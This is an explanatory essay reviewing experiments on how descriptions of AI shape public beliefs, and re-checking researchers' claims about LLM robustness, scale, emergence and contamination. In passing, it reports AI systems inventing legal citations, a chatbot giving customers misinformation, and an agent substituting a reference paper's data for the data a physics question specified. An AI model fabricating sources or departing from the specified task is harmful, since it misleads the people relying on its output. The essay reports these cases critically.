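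Lin is sometimes too strict. The Association for Psychological Science warns that LLMs "can" produce text that is linguistically but not scientifically plausible. Lin objects that the warning ignores tools and checking, but it is true as written and would be useful to an author who has just received a false reference.

Courts have also been uneven. After lawyers in the US case *Mata v. Avianca* submitted citations that AI had invented, some judges issued orders about "AI use" in general, according to Lin, although the risk was fabricated sources. But in *Moffatt v. Air Canada*, a tribunal held the airline responsible for its chatbot's misinformation and rejected the idea that the chatbot was separately responsible. It reached this sensible result without needing to understand how the chatbot predicts text. Legislators may also be able to write good rules about products without knowing how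 a network works, unless a rule depends on a technical term such as "LLM".

### Where the beliefs come from

A survey can't establish why 45% of people choose the database. They may have read the idea somewhere, inferred it from years of using Google, or picked it up from the product. Copilot displayed messages such as "searching for vegetarian restaurants near Soho" before it replied, and Seymour and colleagues point out that these messages matched what participants believed. People also use chatbots much as they use search engines. In Pew's survey, 86% of chatbot users said they used them to search for information.

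If people got the belief mainly from using the product, regular users should hold it more often than other people, and in the Searchlight data they don't. But regular users also differ in other ways that could hide the product's effect. For example, they may follow technology news more closely, and that news could correct the belief.

*Into the black box* (Li, Kim and Lou, 2026) used focus groups to study how people build such theories. Participants interpreted terms like "machine learning", drew conclusions from their own conversations with chatbots and compared chatbots with familiar objects. Public wording plausibly matters, since people can use a term they have heard in their own explanations. But people often can't say accurately where they picked up an idea, and participants in a focus group also hear one another's theories. To find out whether a particular description changes what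 people believe, researchers need to randomly assign people to different descriptions and compare their answers.

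## Experiments on whether wording changes beliefs

Suppose a survey finds that people who call a chatbot a "companion" are more likely to think it has feelings. The word may have given them the idea, or they may have chosen the word because they already had the idea. Loneliness could also explain both. Surveying more people wouldn't settle the question, but an experiment can, because the researcher randomly assigns each person a description to read. If the groups are large enough, people who read "companion" and people who read "tool" will be alike on average in age, loneliness and experience with chatbots, and in traits nobody measured. If their answers then differ by more than chance would explain, the description caused the difference.

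Some experiments replaced a single noun in the description of a machine, while others made the much larger change of telling people that it has intentions. The results depend heavily on which change was made.

### Machines, tools and companions

In *Presenting Large Language Models as Companions Affects What Mental Capacities People Attribute* (2026), Chen, Kim and colleagues assigned 470 American adults without specialist knowledge of computing to watch one of three short videos about LLMs, or no video. The videos had the same narrator, introduction, conclusion and explanation of how LLMs learn from data. They differed in whether they presented LLMs as machines with internal mechanisms, as tools for certain tasks, or as possible social companions with intentions of their own. Participants then rated, on a scale from 1 to 7, how much LLMs have each of 40 mental capacities.

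The average rating was 2.76 in the companion group and 2.40 in the other groups combined. For cognitive capacities, such as reasoning, the averages were 5.00 and 4.47. For capacities that the researchers labelled emotional, such as having intentions, they were 2.15 and 1.62. Ratings of bodily capacities barely differed. The machine and tool videos had no detectable effect on any of these ratings. But people who watched any video were more confident in their ratings than people who watched none, even though the average ratings were about the same.

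The companion video told viewers that LLMs might have intentions and be good company, so it changed more than the wording. The effect remained when the researchers left out the five capacities the video had mentioned, so viewers drew conclusions beyond what it told them. Still, the experiment is better evidence that people believe what an informational video tells them than that a single verb can mislead them. Not every higher rating was a mistake, because the cognitive list included "doing computations", which LLMs plainly do. The ratings for emotional capacities stayed near the bottom of the scale.

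In this experiment, the companion group reported the least trust in what LLMs produce (4.31 out of 7), and the tool group reported the most (4.77). These results contrast with critics' frequent warning that people who see a machine as human-like will trust it too much.

In August 2025, nine months later, Chen and colleagues repeated the experiment with 604 new participants and again found that the companion video raised ratings of LLMs' mental capacities. Participants also answered eight difficult factual questions, such as whether food takes 7 or 30 seconds to reach the stomach, with help from a fictitious LLM called Theta. Half of Theta's answers were wrong, and half contained a contradiction.

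Participants agreed with Theta between 74% and 77% of the time in all four groups, so seeing LLMs as companions did not make people rely on them more. Those who had watched the machine video distinguished more sharply between consistent and self-contradictory answers, agreeing with them 87% and 57% of the time, compared with 85% and 62% across all groups. This caution is useful, but the result needs repeating. Using Theta also seemed to weaken the companion message. Participants in the companion group who had already used Theta rated LLMs' cognitive capacities at 5.41, compared with 5.83 for those who gave their ratings first.

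### One system under several names

In *Look! It's a Computer Program! It's an Algorithm! It's AI!* (2021), Langer, Hunsicker and colleagues changed only the name of the system. In their first study, 397 people, mostly in the UK, each rated one of ten terms without being told anything else about it. "Artificial intelligence" scored 4.01 out of 5 for competence, well above "sophisticated statistical model" (3.44) but slightly below "computer" (4.23). It also sounded the most human-like, at 2.39 against 1.65 for "computer". But when participants judged how the system would compare with a person at 13 tasks, from forecasting the weather to diagnosing mental illness, the name made no detectable difference.

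The second study put the terms into a story about an employee called Chris. In one version, the system judged his performance from recordings of his customer calls. In the other, it told him which part of a machine to check. Each of the 622 participants read one version with one term and rated their trust in the decision from 1 to 7.

| Who or what decides | Trust in judging Chris's performance | Trust in assigning his work |
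|---|---|---|
| A manager | 4.61 | 5.38 |
| Sophisticated statistical model | 3.67 | 4.60 |
| Algorithm | 3.06 | 4.73 |
| Robot | 3.04 | 5.14 |
| Automated system | 2.77 | 4.86 |
| Computer program | 2.66 | 5.28 |
| Artificial intelligence | 2.48 | 4.94 |

Calling the AI a "sophisticated statistical model" raised participants' trust in it to judge performance by more than a point, about three times the effect of the companion video on ratings of mental capacities. But participants trusted the AI least under that name when the task was assigning work. The task affected trust more than any name did, since trust in "artificial intelligence" was almost two and a half points higher for assigning work than for judging performance.

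Langer and colleagues write that "algorithm", "robot" and "sophisticated statistical model" produced more trust overall than "artificial intelligence". But the regression results they cite apply only to the task of judging performance, because that task was the baseline. Averaged over both tasks, the three terms scored only about 0.2 to 0.4 points higher than "artificial intelligence". Each figure in the table comes from fewer than 50 people, so small differences between neighbouring terms mean little.

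The study is most useful as a warning to other researchers that they could confirm or contradict an earlier finding just by choosing a different noun. It partly repeated a 2018 experiment by Min Kyung Lee, who had found no significant difference between trust in a human manager and trust in an "algorithm" for assigning work. Langer and colleagues also found no significant difference when they called the system a "computer program" or a "robot". But when they used Lee's word, "algorithm", people trusted the system significantly less than the manager.

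These results do not support the idea that calling software "AI" generally makes people trust it more. However, they predate ChatGPT, and "large language model" was not among the ten terms. People who now use AI products every day may react to the name differently.

### Human-like and plain descriptions

Most complaints about vocabulary concern verbs such as "thinks" and "decides". Inie, Druga and colleagues (2024), in *From "AI" to Probabilistic Automation*, tested such wording on 954 people, using eight pairs of imaginary products that included drones, legal advisers and shopping assistants. Each participant saw one product in a pair described in human-like terms and the other in plain terms, and chose which to trust. The researchers randomly assigned the human-like description, so differences in the products' own appeal should have cancelled out.

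When people chose which product they would trust for their own use, they picked the one described in human-like terms in 2,544 of 4,985 cases, or 51%. If the choices were independent, the margin of error is about 1.4 percentage points, so the experiment could have detected a modest general preference. One of the researchers was the linguist Emily Bender, who has criticised human-like terms such as "hallucination", so the result is unlikely to reflect a wish to defend such terms.

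People did prefer human-like descriptions of personal assistants in both rounds of the experiment, although the researchers changed the type of human-like wording between rounds. For drones, people preferred plain descriptions in the first round but not in the second. With so many comparisons, a few such differences would appear by chance.

The main weakness is that participants had to choose a product even if they distrusted both. Some said they picked the one that would do less damage if it failed. If the human-like wording had made someone warier of both products, their choice would not have shown it.

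Hou, Hao and colleagues (2026), in *Does Anthropomorphic Language Impact Public Perceptions of AI?*, avoided this problem by giving each participant only one version. Participants read seven or eight pages from published explanatory articles about either LLMs or recommendation systems. In one passage, the human-like version states that nobody fully understands how the models "think and make the decisions they do", while the plain version refers to "the mechanisms behind them". Before and after reading, participants answered questions about who is responsible when AI causes harm, whether people might lose control of it, whether it will replace workers, whether safety testing works and whether AI is good for society.

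The researchers measured the evidence with Bayes factors, which compare how well two hypotheses predict the data. A Bayes factor of 5 in favour of "no effect" means the results were five times as likely if the wording made no difference as if it did. A Bayes factor can therefore provide evidence that there is no meaningful effect, whereas a non-significant result in an ordinary significance test shows only that the test didn't find one.

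For the two technologies combined, the evidence favoured no effect on 12 of 13 measures and was inconclusive on the other. For LLMs alone, it favoured no effect on seven measures, weakly favoured an effect on one (whether AI will match human teachers), and was inconclusive on five. Those five included fear of losing control and the responsibility that people assigned to the AI itself, both of which matter to critics of human-like language. Hou and colleagues did not directly ask whether LLMs think or feel, so their results do not conflict with the effect of the companion video.

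They did check whether readers adopted the language, by asking them to describe a conversation between a person and a chatbot. For the LLM articles, the evidence was about 18 to 1 in favor of the two versions making no difference to how many human-like expressions readers used.

*Can AI Debias the News?* (2026) found that replacing emotive words in partisan articles with milder synonyms had no detectable effect on how readers from the other side judged the articles. The researchers concluded that perceived bias depends mainly on how an article frames its argument. They also used language models to simulate readers. The simulated readers reacted more strongly than real people on some measures, so such simulations could overstate the effect of wording.

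In *Mental Models of Autonomy and Sentience Shape Reactions to AI*, Pauketat, Shank and colleagues (2025) ran four experiments in which 2,702 people read about an AI that was autonomous, sentient (able to sense and feel), both or neither. Describing the AI as sentient did more to make people attribute a mind to it and give AI moral consideration, while describing it as autonomous did more to make AI seem threatening. Neither description consistently changed which policies people supported.

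The claim that vocabulary misleads the public is therefore too broad. Telling people that an AI is a companion or has feelings changes what they believe about its mind, but replacing "thinks" with a neutral verb in an otherwise identical article seems to change little, at least at first. A high AnthroScore in a headline is evidence of how the journalist wrote, but not of what readers came to believe.

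### Headlines about catastrophe

Some critics argue that stories about AI wiping out humanity distract the public from harms AI already causes, such as biased decisions and misinformation. *Existential risk narratives about AI do not distract from its immediate harms* (Hoes and Gilardi, 2025) tested this claim in three experiments with 10,800 people in the US and the UK. Participants read five headlines with short opening texts about AI's existential risks, its immediate risks or its benefits, while a control group read none. For consistency, the researchers had ChatGPT rewrite real headlines in the style of the New York Times.

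The table shows how the ratings of people who read about existential risks differed from those of the control group. Empty cells mean the study did not use that measure.

| Belief | February 2024 | May 2024 | June 2024 |
|---|---|---|---|
| AI can cause existential catastrophe (1–5) | +0.28 | | +0.25 |
| AI can cause immediate harms (1–5) | +0.18 | | +0.12 |
| Immediate harms are likely (1–10) | | +0.36 | +0.07 |
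| Immediate harms would have a large impact (1–10) | | −0.42 | +0.11 |

The headlines made catastrophe seem more possible by about a quarter of a point on a five-point scale. Their effect on views of immediate harms was mostly positive or too small to distinguish from chance. Only the fall of 0.42 in May supports the distraction argument. It narrowly missed significance once the researchers corrected for the number of tests, and the larger June study did not replicate it. The correction matters because they had preregistered 69 hypotheses. At the usual 5% threshold, three or four would be expected to pass by chance even if all were false.

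This is good evidence against the idea that readers who start worrying about extinction stop worrying about bias. But a participant can rate both risks as high, while a parliament that spends a month on one has less time for the other. *Anthropomorphism in the age of Large Language Models* (2026), a review of the risks of human-like descriptions, similarly notes that the finding concerns individuals and leaves open whether such stories affect funding, expertise or regulators' attention.

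Hou and colleagues also gave 97 people articles about severe dangers from AI. Afterward, participants viewed AI's effect on society much less positively, with evidence of about 147,000 to 1 that the change was real. They were also less confident in safety testing. Both results compare the same people before and after reading, with no control group. The safety-testing result is weaker because the researchers asked different questions before and after, in the same order for everyone, so some of the apparent change may come from the questions. This wasn't a problem when they compared human-like and plain versions, since both groups answered the same questions.

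None of these experiments compared an exaggerated headline with an accurate one about the same result, so they can't show how much hype misleads people. In a direct test, researchers would take a real finding, such as a model's score on a medical exam, and randomly assign people to read an accurate report, an inflated one, or an inflated one followed by a correction. The researchers could then ask participants what the model had actually done, because those answers can be marked right or wrong, unlike opinions about whether AI is good for society.

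### Legislators as subjects

In late 2021, two political scientists working with an AI think tank sent each of about 7,300 US state legislators one of six emails, chosen at random. *In shaping AI policy stories about social impacts are just as important* (Schiff and Schiff, 2024) describes the experiment. Some emails told a story, such as the wrongful arrest of Robert Williams after a facial-recognition error, while others gave factual information. Both kinds emphasised either economic competition or ethics. A control email only introduced the think tank.

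According to the full study, *Narratives and expert information in agenda-setting*, stories raised engagement by 34% and expert information by 28% compared with the control message. Engagement meant clicking on a link, or registering for or attending a webinar. The percentages are relative, so if 3% of offices had engaged with the control message, a 34% increase would bring that to about 4%. Economic and ethical messages worked equally well.

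This experiment measured what people did in their ordinary work, which is a strength. But a click shows only interest, and a staff member may have clicked instead of the legislator. The results show that a story can get a legislator's office to look at AI policy, but they don't show that it changes the legislator's beliefs about AI.

Experiments on the public may be a reasonable guide to how other groups respond. *Out of the Loop Again* (2025), a study of automated nuclear systems, cites Kertzer's 2022 analysis of 162 experimental effects tested on both political elites and the public. The direction of the effect did not differ between the two groups in over 98% of cases, and the size did not differ in almost 90%. Because the gaps have been larger on nuclear issues, the 2025 study also included its own experiment on 117 British MPs. Researchers could run similar experiments to test how legislators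 respond to descriptions of LLMs.

### One session and years of news

Most of these experiments recruited people through Prolific, a website for paid studies. Random assignment still makes the groups comparable, so an unrepresentative sample distorts the difference between them less than it distorts a survey percentage. But a description could affect people who have never used a chatbot more than people who answer online questionnaires for money. Brodeur, Cook and Valenta (2025), in *Perceptions of Artificial Intelligence and Environmental Sustainability*, did use a representative sample, of 2,142 Americans, to test positive and negative accounts of AI's environmental impact.

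A bigger limitation is that the experiments on videos, articles and headlines measured beliefs in the same session, so nobody knows whether the effects lasted until the next day. Small effects could also build up over hundreds of articles, as Hou and colleagues acknowledge. Their participants had already spent years hearing that AI "thinks" and "learns", which may have left little for a few more pages to change. That is a fair reason not to treat the result as final, but it isn't evidence of a cumulative effect. To test for one, researchers would have to vary what people read for months and keep measuring their beliefs.

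Self-reported trust is also a poor measure of behaviour. The companion and tool videos produced different levels of stated trust in the first study by Chen and colleagues, but participants relied on Theta to a similar degree in the second. The second study had low stakes, because participants lost nothing by accepting a false answer about digestion. People may behave differently when they ask a chatbot about a medicine they are about to take, or when they have been confiding in it for months.

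## Five claims researchers repeat about language models, checked again

Small effects of wording could build up over years of repetition, including repetition by researchers. Rogers and Luccioni examined five claims that recur in papers on LLMs: that the models are robust, that they are the state of the art, that they owe their success to scale, that they are general-purpose technologies and that they have "emergent properties". They argued that each claim has many caveats, which researchers mention much less often than the claim itself, though they did not call the claims completely false. They also argued that researchers who repeat the claims uncritically contribute to "narratives shaped by business interests" and may mislead the public.

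### Does repetition spread the claims?

The two parts of this argument need different evidence. Experiments can show that a claim has weak support, and most of the paper reviews such experiments. To show that repetition spreads a claim, someone would have to follow it from papers into company statements or the press. Rogers and Luccioni didn't do this, nor did they count how often researchers leave out the caveats.

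*News coverage of artificial intelligence reflects business and government hype* (Dandurand, McKelvey and Roberge, 2023) is the only article they cite on the role of business interests. It summarises a study of Canadian newspapers from 2012 to 2021. Yoshua Bengio's name appeared nearly 500 times in 344 articles, while Stephen Hawking, the most-cited critic of AI, had 71 mentions. These counts are good evidence that reporters relied on a few enthusiasts. But Dandurand and colleagues also found that these experts rarely discussed the technical side of their research in the press, and the study period ended before ChatGPT was released. The article is therefore weak evidence on whether a sentence about robustness in a conference paper ever reaches a newspaper.

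The general-purpose claim comes closest to supporting the second part. Rogers and Luccioni found it in research papers, two of them with co-authors from OpenAI, and also in *Forbes*. But the magazine could have picked up the idea directly from the industry rather than from academics.

Researchers also repeat unfavourable findings. *LLLMs* (Kostikova, Wang and colleagues, 2025) searched 250,000 papers and identified 14,648 on the limitations of LLMs. By 2025 such work made up over 30% of LLM papers. A paper about one limitation can still repeat a weak claim about something else.

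### Robustness

Early AI programs built from hand-written rules failed completely when a question fell outside those rules. Researchers often say LLMs are more robust because pretraining on broad text helps them handle unfamiliar input. Rogers and Luccioni agreed that complete failure had become less of a problem, but considered the models brittle in other ways. Slightly rewording a prompt could change the answer, and an evaluation of 30 models found all of them sensitive to formatting. Models also took shortcuts, relying on patterns that happened to accompany the right answer in the training data but didn't hold elsewhere.

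Some newer evidence comes from *TheoPhysEval* (Chandra, Mahajan and colleagues, October 2026), which tested five AI agents on 50 unpublished research calculations in theoretical physics. The test wasn't measuring robustness, but many of the problems are altered versions of published calculations, which is a good way to catch shortcuts. One concerns a kind of stretched-out black hole in four dimensions, whereas the published paper used five. Gemini 3.8 Flash and GLM 5.3 applied the five-dimensional formulas without adapting them and got it wrong, while GPT-6 Astra and Claude Opus 5.5 got it right. On another problem, however, Opus used starting data from a reference paper instead of the data specified in the question. It didn't make that mistake when it had no web access.

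Astra, the best agent, solved 49 of the 50 problems and so largely avoided these traps. Weaker agents did not, so "LLMs are robust" and "LLMs are brittle" are both too broad. The problems were also carefully specified and came from a specialised field, and Chandra and colleagues ran the full set only once for each agent under each condition. A high score in physics doesn't settle Rogers and Luccioni's concern about cases such as asylum applications, where a machine-translation error can have serious consequences for people whose language is poorly represented in the training data.

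### State of the art

Rogers and Luccioni objected that papers claiming state-of-the-art results often mixed up fine-tuned and few-shot performance. A fine-tuned model has had extra training on examples of the task, while a few-shot model gets only a handful of examples in its prompt. On SuperGLUE, a set of language tests, GPT-3 scored 71.8 with a few examples, but a fine-tuned version of the older and much smaller RoBERTa scored 84.6. RoBERTa is also an LLM under their definition, so their objection applies to claims that few-shot models lead the field, not to all such claims about LLMs.

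Newer tests show that such comparisons go out of date quickly. In February 2025 Chung, Gao and colleagues, in *Theoretical Physics Benchmark (TPBench)*, described their research-level problems as "mostly unsolved". That October *CMT-Benchmark* (2025) reported that the best of 17 models, GPT-5, solved 30% of 50 problems in the physics of matter, and that no model solved 18 of them. A year later Astra scored 98% on Chandra and colleagues' test. The three tests use different problems, so the figures don't form a single trend, but Chandra and colleagues judged their own problems to be more advanced on average than those in other collections they had examined.

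They compared the agents with human experts and concluded that the best agents now match world experts at calculation. A typical problem would take such an expert about a day or less. A small model trained to sort film reviews can't compete on these problems, so the objection is much weaker here than it was for the language tests of 2024. It still applies to narrow jobs such as picking out the names in a text, where a cheap specialised model might do as well or better.

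The claim is again too broad in referring to "LLMs". The two agents with open-weight models, whose trained parameters anyone can download, solved 27 and 21 of the problems. Calculation is also only part of physics, and Chandra and colleagues say that agents were not yet good at choosing interesting questions or at switching to an easier one when stuck. They base this on experience and conversations rather than measurement.

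### Scale

The strongest evidence that scale improves language models comes from comparing models of similar design. *Eight Things to Know about Large Language Models* (Bowman, 2023) compares OpenAI's first GPT, which could label text but generally could not write coherently, with GPT-3, which was useful for a wide range of language tasks. Their designs hardly differed, but training GPT-3 took roughly 20,000 times as much computation. OpenAI also predicted one overall measure of GPT-4's performance from small models that together used about 0.1% of the resources GPT-4 used.

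Rogers and Luccioni replied that several things had grown at once. Between BERT and Google's 2022 model PaLM, the number of parameters rose about 1,600-fold and the amount of training text about 240-fold. Developers had also improved the quality of the text, so nobody can tell from that comparison how much each change contributed. Some later models did well despite being much smaller than GPT-3.

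Evidence from 2026 supports this part of their case. Sam McCandlish of Anthropic credited better algorithms for many of the year's gains. In the physics test, DeepSeek's agent processed about a billion tokens and Astra about 37 million, yet Astra solved almost twice as many problems. Models use different amounts of computing per token, so the comparison is imprecise, but processing more text did not make up for having a weaker model.

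Another part of their argument has become less convincing. They argued that an LLM's data limits what computation can achieve, because new knowledge has to come from sources that people created, whereas a chess or Go program can learn by playing. Developers now train models on problems with checkable answers, which gives similar feedback. The model attempts a solution, a program checks it, and the training strengthens whatever worked. Bowman had already compared reinforcement learning for language models with the methods behind superhuman Go programs. People still have to supply many of the problems and checks, but human writing no longer looks like a firm limit on what a model can learn.

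### General-purpose technology

Economists reserve the term "general-purpose technology" for inventions such as the wheel, the printing press and electricity. One widely accepted definition, by Richard Lipsey and Kenneth Carlaw, has four criteria, and only 24 technologies in history meet them. In 2024 Rogers and Luccioni thought it was hard to say that LLMs met them.

| Criterion | Rogers and Luccioni in 2024 | Position in late 2026 |
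|---|---|---|
| A single, recognisable technology | No | Depends on the definition of "LLM" |
| Wide use across the economy | No | Wide use by individuals; the spread across industries is less clear |
| Many different uses | Limited, and mostly as an auxiliary tool | Yes |
| Many spillover effects | Too early to tell | Early signs, especially in research |

Their evidence that LLMs "are currently not widely used in different domains" was already out of date, because the works they cited were from 2018 and 2021, before ChatGPT existed. By February 2026, 49% of American adults in Pew's survey used chatbots. That figure counts people, not industries, and personal uses such as asking for a recipe have little effect on the economy. Microsoft's $24.1 billion in annual revenue from OpenAI suggests that businesses are spending heavily, but doesn't show how many kinds of business are doing so.

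Rogers and Luccioni also attributed ChatGPT's sudden popularity to its simple interface rather than to new technology. That may be right, but the criterion is whether people use a technology widely, not why they started.

Variety of use is the easiest criterion to meet, since people apply the same models to web searches, legal contracts, programming and physics. Whether LLMs are a single technology depends partly on how they are defined. Rogers and Luccioni's definition covers everything from tables of word counts to GPT-4, which makes the category look like a jumble. Shanahan's strict definition, a function from a sequence of tokens to probabilities for the next one, describes something much more uniform, which can still have varied uses, as electricity does.

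Chandra and colleagues describe a spillover, or effect on other activities, in their own field. Some calculations that supervisors might once have given new researchers as a first project are no longer suitable, because an agent can do them for a few dollars. That effect is small compared with those of printing. Calling LLMs a general-purpose technology was premature on the evidence of 2024 and is reasonable now, with some doubt about how far the spillovers will go.

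### Emergent abilities

Researchers use "emergent" in several incompatible senses. Rogers and Luccioni identified the first four in this table. *Why are LLMs' abilities emergent?* (2025) discusses the last sense, which refers to training loss, a measure of how badly a model predicts text.

| An ability is emergent if... | Difficulty |
|---|---|
| the model has it without explicit training for it | The training text may contain examples that nobody noticed |
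| the model learned it from its pretraining text | This is what training is for, and it is almost the opposite of the sense above |
| larger models have it and smaller ones don't | Better training may give it to a small model |
| it appears suddenly and unpredictably as models grow | The suddenness may come from the scoring |
| models with lower training loss have it and those with higher loss don't | It no longer concerns size, since a small model with better training can have a lower loss |

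An all-or-nothing score can make steady progress look sudden. Suppose five models of increasing size solve addition problems with ten-digit answers. If a model gets each digit right with probability p, and its errors are independent, it gets the whole answer right with probability p¹⁰.

| Chance of getting each digit right | Average number of wrong digits | Chance that the whole answer is right | Likely score out of 20 sums |
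|---|---|---|---|
| 50% | 5 | 0.1% | 0 |
| 60% | 4 | 0.6% | 0 |
| 70% | 3 | 2.8% | 0 or 1 |
| 80% | 2 | 11% | About 2 |
| 90% | 1 | 35% | About 7 |

The five models improve by the same amount at each step if a researcher counts wrong digits, but if only perfect answers count, the first three seem unable to add and the last two can.

Schaeffer, Miranda and Koyejo (2023), in *Are Emergent Abilities of Large Language Models a Mirage?*, tested this explanation on the GPT-3 family. They kept the models' answers to arithmetic problems and changed only the scoring. Accuracy on whole answers jumped as the models grew, but the number of wrong digits fell smoothly. When they added more test questions, even the smallest model scored above chance. They also examined BIG-Bench, a large collection of tests, and found that over 92% of the abilities labelled emergent appeared under two scoring rules, exact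 match and all-or-nothing marking of multiple-choice questions.

"Are Emergent Abilities of Large Language Models a Mirage?" states that nothing in it should be read as claiming that LLMs cannot have emergent abilities. An article from Stanford HAI, the university's AI institute, quotes Rylan Schaeffer, who co-wrote the paper, going further and saying that the mirage "only exists because of the programmers' choice of metric". Quanta Magazine's coverage was more careful, noting that other scientists did not think the work fully dispelled the idea of emergence.

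Later experiments justify that caution. *Understanding Emergent Abilities of Language Models from the Loss Perspective* (2024) used multiple-choice exam questions and measured the probability that a model gave to the correct answer, a measure that can rise gradually. Performance still rose sharply only after training loss fell below a threshold. *Random Scaling of Emergent Capabilities* (2025) compared models with different random starting points. On addition problems longer than those in training, the models' results fell into two groups even under a continuous score. However, that score depends on the worst token in each answer, so one bad digit still counts heavily.

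*Emergent Abilities in Large Language Models* (2025), a survey, lists tasks that still show jumps, such as modular arithmetic, and criticises a formula that Schaeffer and colleagues used to detect them. The formula divides the gap between the best and worst scores by the median step from one model to the next. If four models score 5%, 10%, 20% and 90%, the gap is 85 and the median step is 10, which gives 8.5. The threshold for emergence was 100, so the formula would miss the obvious jump from 20% to 90%. But the 92% figure doesn't depend on this formula, because it came from a hand-made list.

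A sudden jump under a strict score can also matter in practice, since a bank can't use a sum with one wrong digit. Rogers and Luccioni reply that in that case the suddenness comes from the score and isn't specific to LLMs, and Schaeffer and colleagues produced similar jumps in simple image-processing networks.

For safety, whether anyone can predict an ability matters more than how sharp the curves are, though much of the disagreement is about the curves. Bowman notes that GPT-3 had been widely available for several months before researchers discovered it could reason step by step. A smooth curve drawn afterwards would not have helped a developer who never thought to test for that ability. Researchers still repeat the claim, though some now include the main caveat. *Agentic Large Language Models* (2026) describes emergent abilities as among the most interesting results of scaling, then gives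 the objection by Schaeffer and colleagues in the next paragraph.

### Could the models have copied their answers?

The objection Rogers and Luccioni applied most widely was contamination, the presence of test questions or near copies in the training data. By 2024 a public index listed 375 entries on contamination, and one study had found that GPT models scored higher on older tests than on new ones. Contamination was one reason to doubt GPT-4's bar exam score. Rogers and Luccioni argued that even a newly written question might closely resemble something in the training text, and that researchers might have given OpenAI their trickiest unpublished examples by testing its models on them.

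Proofs of open problems are the clearest evidence that language models do more than copy, because there was no answer to copy. Chandra and colleagues list several open problems that AI agents solved in 2026. One is the Navier–Stokes problem, one of the seven Millennium Prize problems. OpenAI's proof shows that the equations for fluid flow can break down in finite time.

Famous proofs are selected for success, so they don't show how often an agent succeeds. *OpenProblemBench* (2026) provides a rate for 82 unresolved problems from mathematics and theoretical physics. Four AI models, working without an answer key, judged that GPT-6 Astra solved 14.0% on average, or about 11 or 12 problems. Model judges can accept wrong solutions or reject correct ones, but nobody could have leaked the answers to these problems.

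The physics test is less certain. The experts had not published their answers, but some had used AI tools while solving the problems, so Chandra and colleagues could not rule out leaks. Two details count against copying as the main explanation. On the black-hole problem, copying the published formulas produced a wrong answer. The researchers also marked several of Astra's answers wrong at first, then found that the experts' solutions contained errors and Astra was right. Astra would probably have repeated those errors if it had copied the experts' answers.

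The results do show a great deal of memorisation. Without web access, Astra and Opus each solved 46 problems, including some that depend on formulas from papers they had not received. Chandra and colleagues conclude that the models have memorised large parts of the physics literature. Remembering a method is different from having seen the answer, and human experts rely on memory too. But this memorisation means the results can't show emergence in the strongest sense, in which an ability has no basis in the training data.

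The contamination objection therefore fails against the new proofs and is weak against the physics scores. It is still a serious objection to older results on public tests, because the fact that a model solved an open problem in 2026 doesn't show how an earlier model achieved its scores in 2023.

### Sceptical claims that outlived their evidence

Old failures can mislead readers as much as old successes. In his 2021 paper on underclaiming, Bowman showed how researchers overstated sceptical findings when citing them. Emily Bender and Alexander Koller had argued in 2020 that a system trained only on the form of language cannot learn meaning, which they defined as the relation between language and the world outside it. Bowman found the argument convincing under that definition, but pointed out that it does not predict how well a model will translate or answer questions in text. Other researchers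 cited it as evidence that models performed such tasks by exploiting biased patterns. One paper used it to justify a new training method, even though that method also trained the model only on text.

Some tests are also built by adversarial collection, in which people write questions, try them on a particular model, and keep mainly the ones it gets wrong. That model can score zero by design, and similar models will probably do badly too. Bowman found papers that cited such scores as general evidence about language models without mentioning how the questions had been chosen.

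Bowman was concerned about researchers' credibility, but he also thought societies would not prepare for powerful systems if experts kept telling them that progress was an illusion.

*Eight Things to Know*, written partly for policymakers, warned that investment makes models predictably more capable overall, but that specific skills are hard to foresee. It also warned that a few minutes with a chatbot can mislead, because a model that fails at a task may succeed when someone rewords the request, and one impressive answer may come from memory. The paper described a competition from summer 2021 in which forecasters with cash incentives predicted models' scores on two tests over the next four years. After one year, the results were well above the consensus forecast for 2024.

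Bowman worked for both Anthropic and New York University when he wrote the paper, and he said its views were common among researchers "largely based in private labs". Rogers and Luccioni could fairly say that industry shaped his account. But he also told policymakers that developers could not reliably steer their models or explain how they work, which is an awkward message for a company to promote.

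*Frontier Lag* (Gringras and Salahshoor, 2026) measured the delay behind many outdated claims. It used software to examine 18,574 papers that evaluated LLMs, mostly from their titles and abstracts, and compared the best model each paper tested with the best one available at the time. The median gap was 10.45 points on an index from the research group Epoch AI, more than the 7.9 points between Claude 3.7 Sonnet and the much stronger Claude Opus 4.5. Yet about 52.5% of the abstracts drew conclusions about AI in general.

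The size of the gap is uncertain because most papers didn't say when they ran their tests, so Gringras and Salahshoor usually assumed a date six months before publication. Among the 746 papers that gave a date, the median gap was 3.52 points. The gap could be larger in the other papers, because researchers who reported dates may have been more careful and also chosen newer models.

The study did not confirm that papers with negative conclusions lag further behind than papers with positive ones. Even so, the same delay weakens a negative finding more, because newer models can usually do what older ones could and may also succeed where they failed.

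Rogers and Luccioni did this themselves. Besides using old sources on adoption, they presented a 2019 statement that deep-learning systems are "unable to make sense of situations that deviate slightly from their training data" as a description of such systems in 2024. They also cited newer evidence of brittleness, including on GPT-4, so their argument didn't depend on that quotation. A reader who cited *CMT-Benchmark* today as proof that AI cannot do research-level physics would be making the same mistake, with more serious results.

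Old studies can still be useful. *The Half-Lives of Generative-AI Evidence* (2026), an audit of 40 publications, found that the newest model each one named was typically about nine months old at publication. It recommends separating the measurement, which remains valid for the system tested, from claims about what AI can do now.

### Remedies and what they cost

A paper might meet Rogers and Luccioni's request for clear definitions by replacing "LLM" with "a Transformer-based autoregressive language model with 200 billion parameters". The phrase is clumsy, and researchers who test commercial models often can't be that specific because companies keep the number of parameters secret. They can at least give the exact version, test date and settings, but few do. Gringras and Salahshoor found a test date in only 18.4% of the papers they could read in full. Among those on reasoning models, 21.2%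 disclosed whether the reasoning mode was on. Gringras and Salahshoor propose a 13-item checklist, which would take some time to complete but require no new experiments.

Bowman proposes that anyone reporting a failure say what kind of model failed, whether it is much weaker than the best available, and whether the test was designed to trick it or a similar model. The rule doesn't cover exaggerated successes. Bowman limited it to failures on purpose, because developers try to preserve successes from one generation of models to the next and to remove failures.

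The most contested remedy is to stop using closed models, such as GPT-4, as baselines (the systems a new method is compared with). Their secret training data may include the test data, their owners can change or withdraw them, and researchers who use them pay a company while doing unpaid work for it. Rogers and Luccioni spoke to an academic whose laboratory capped its spending on OpenAI's models at $10,000 a month. They recommended open models but accepted that some studies of closed ones, such as audits, are useful.

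This is good advice for testing whether a new training method works, since others can inspect an open model and repeat the comparison, but it would be bad advice for measuring what AI can do. If Chandra and colleagues had tested only open-weight models, their best result would have been 27 out of 50 instead of 49, and readers could have concluded that AI agents fail at nearly half of such calculations. On the open problems, the full-size open-weight models scored between 5.5% and 6.7%, less than half of Astra's rate. Excluding closed models would therefore lead to more of the underclaiming that Bowman described.

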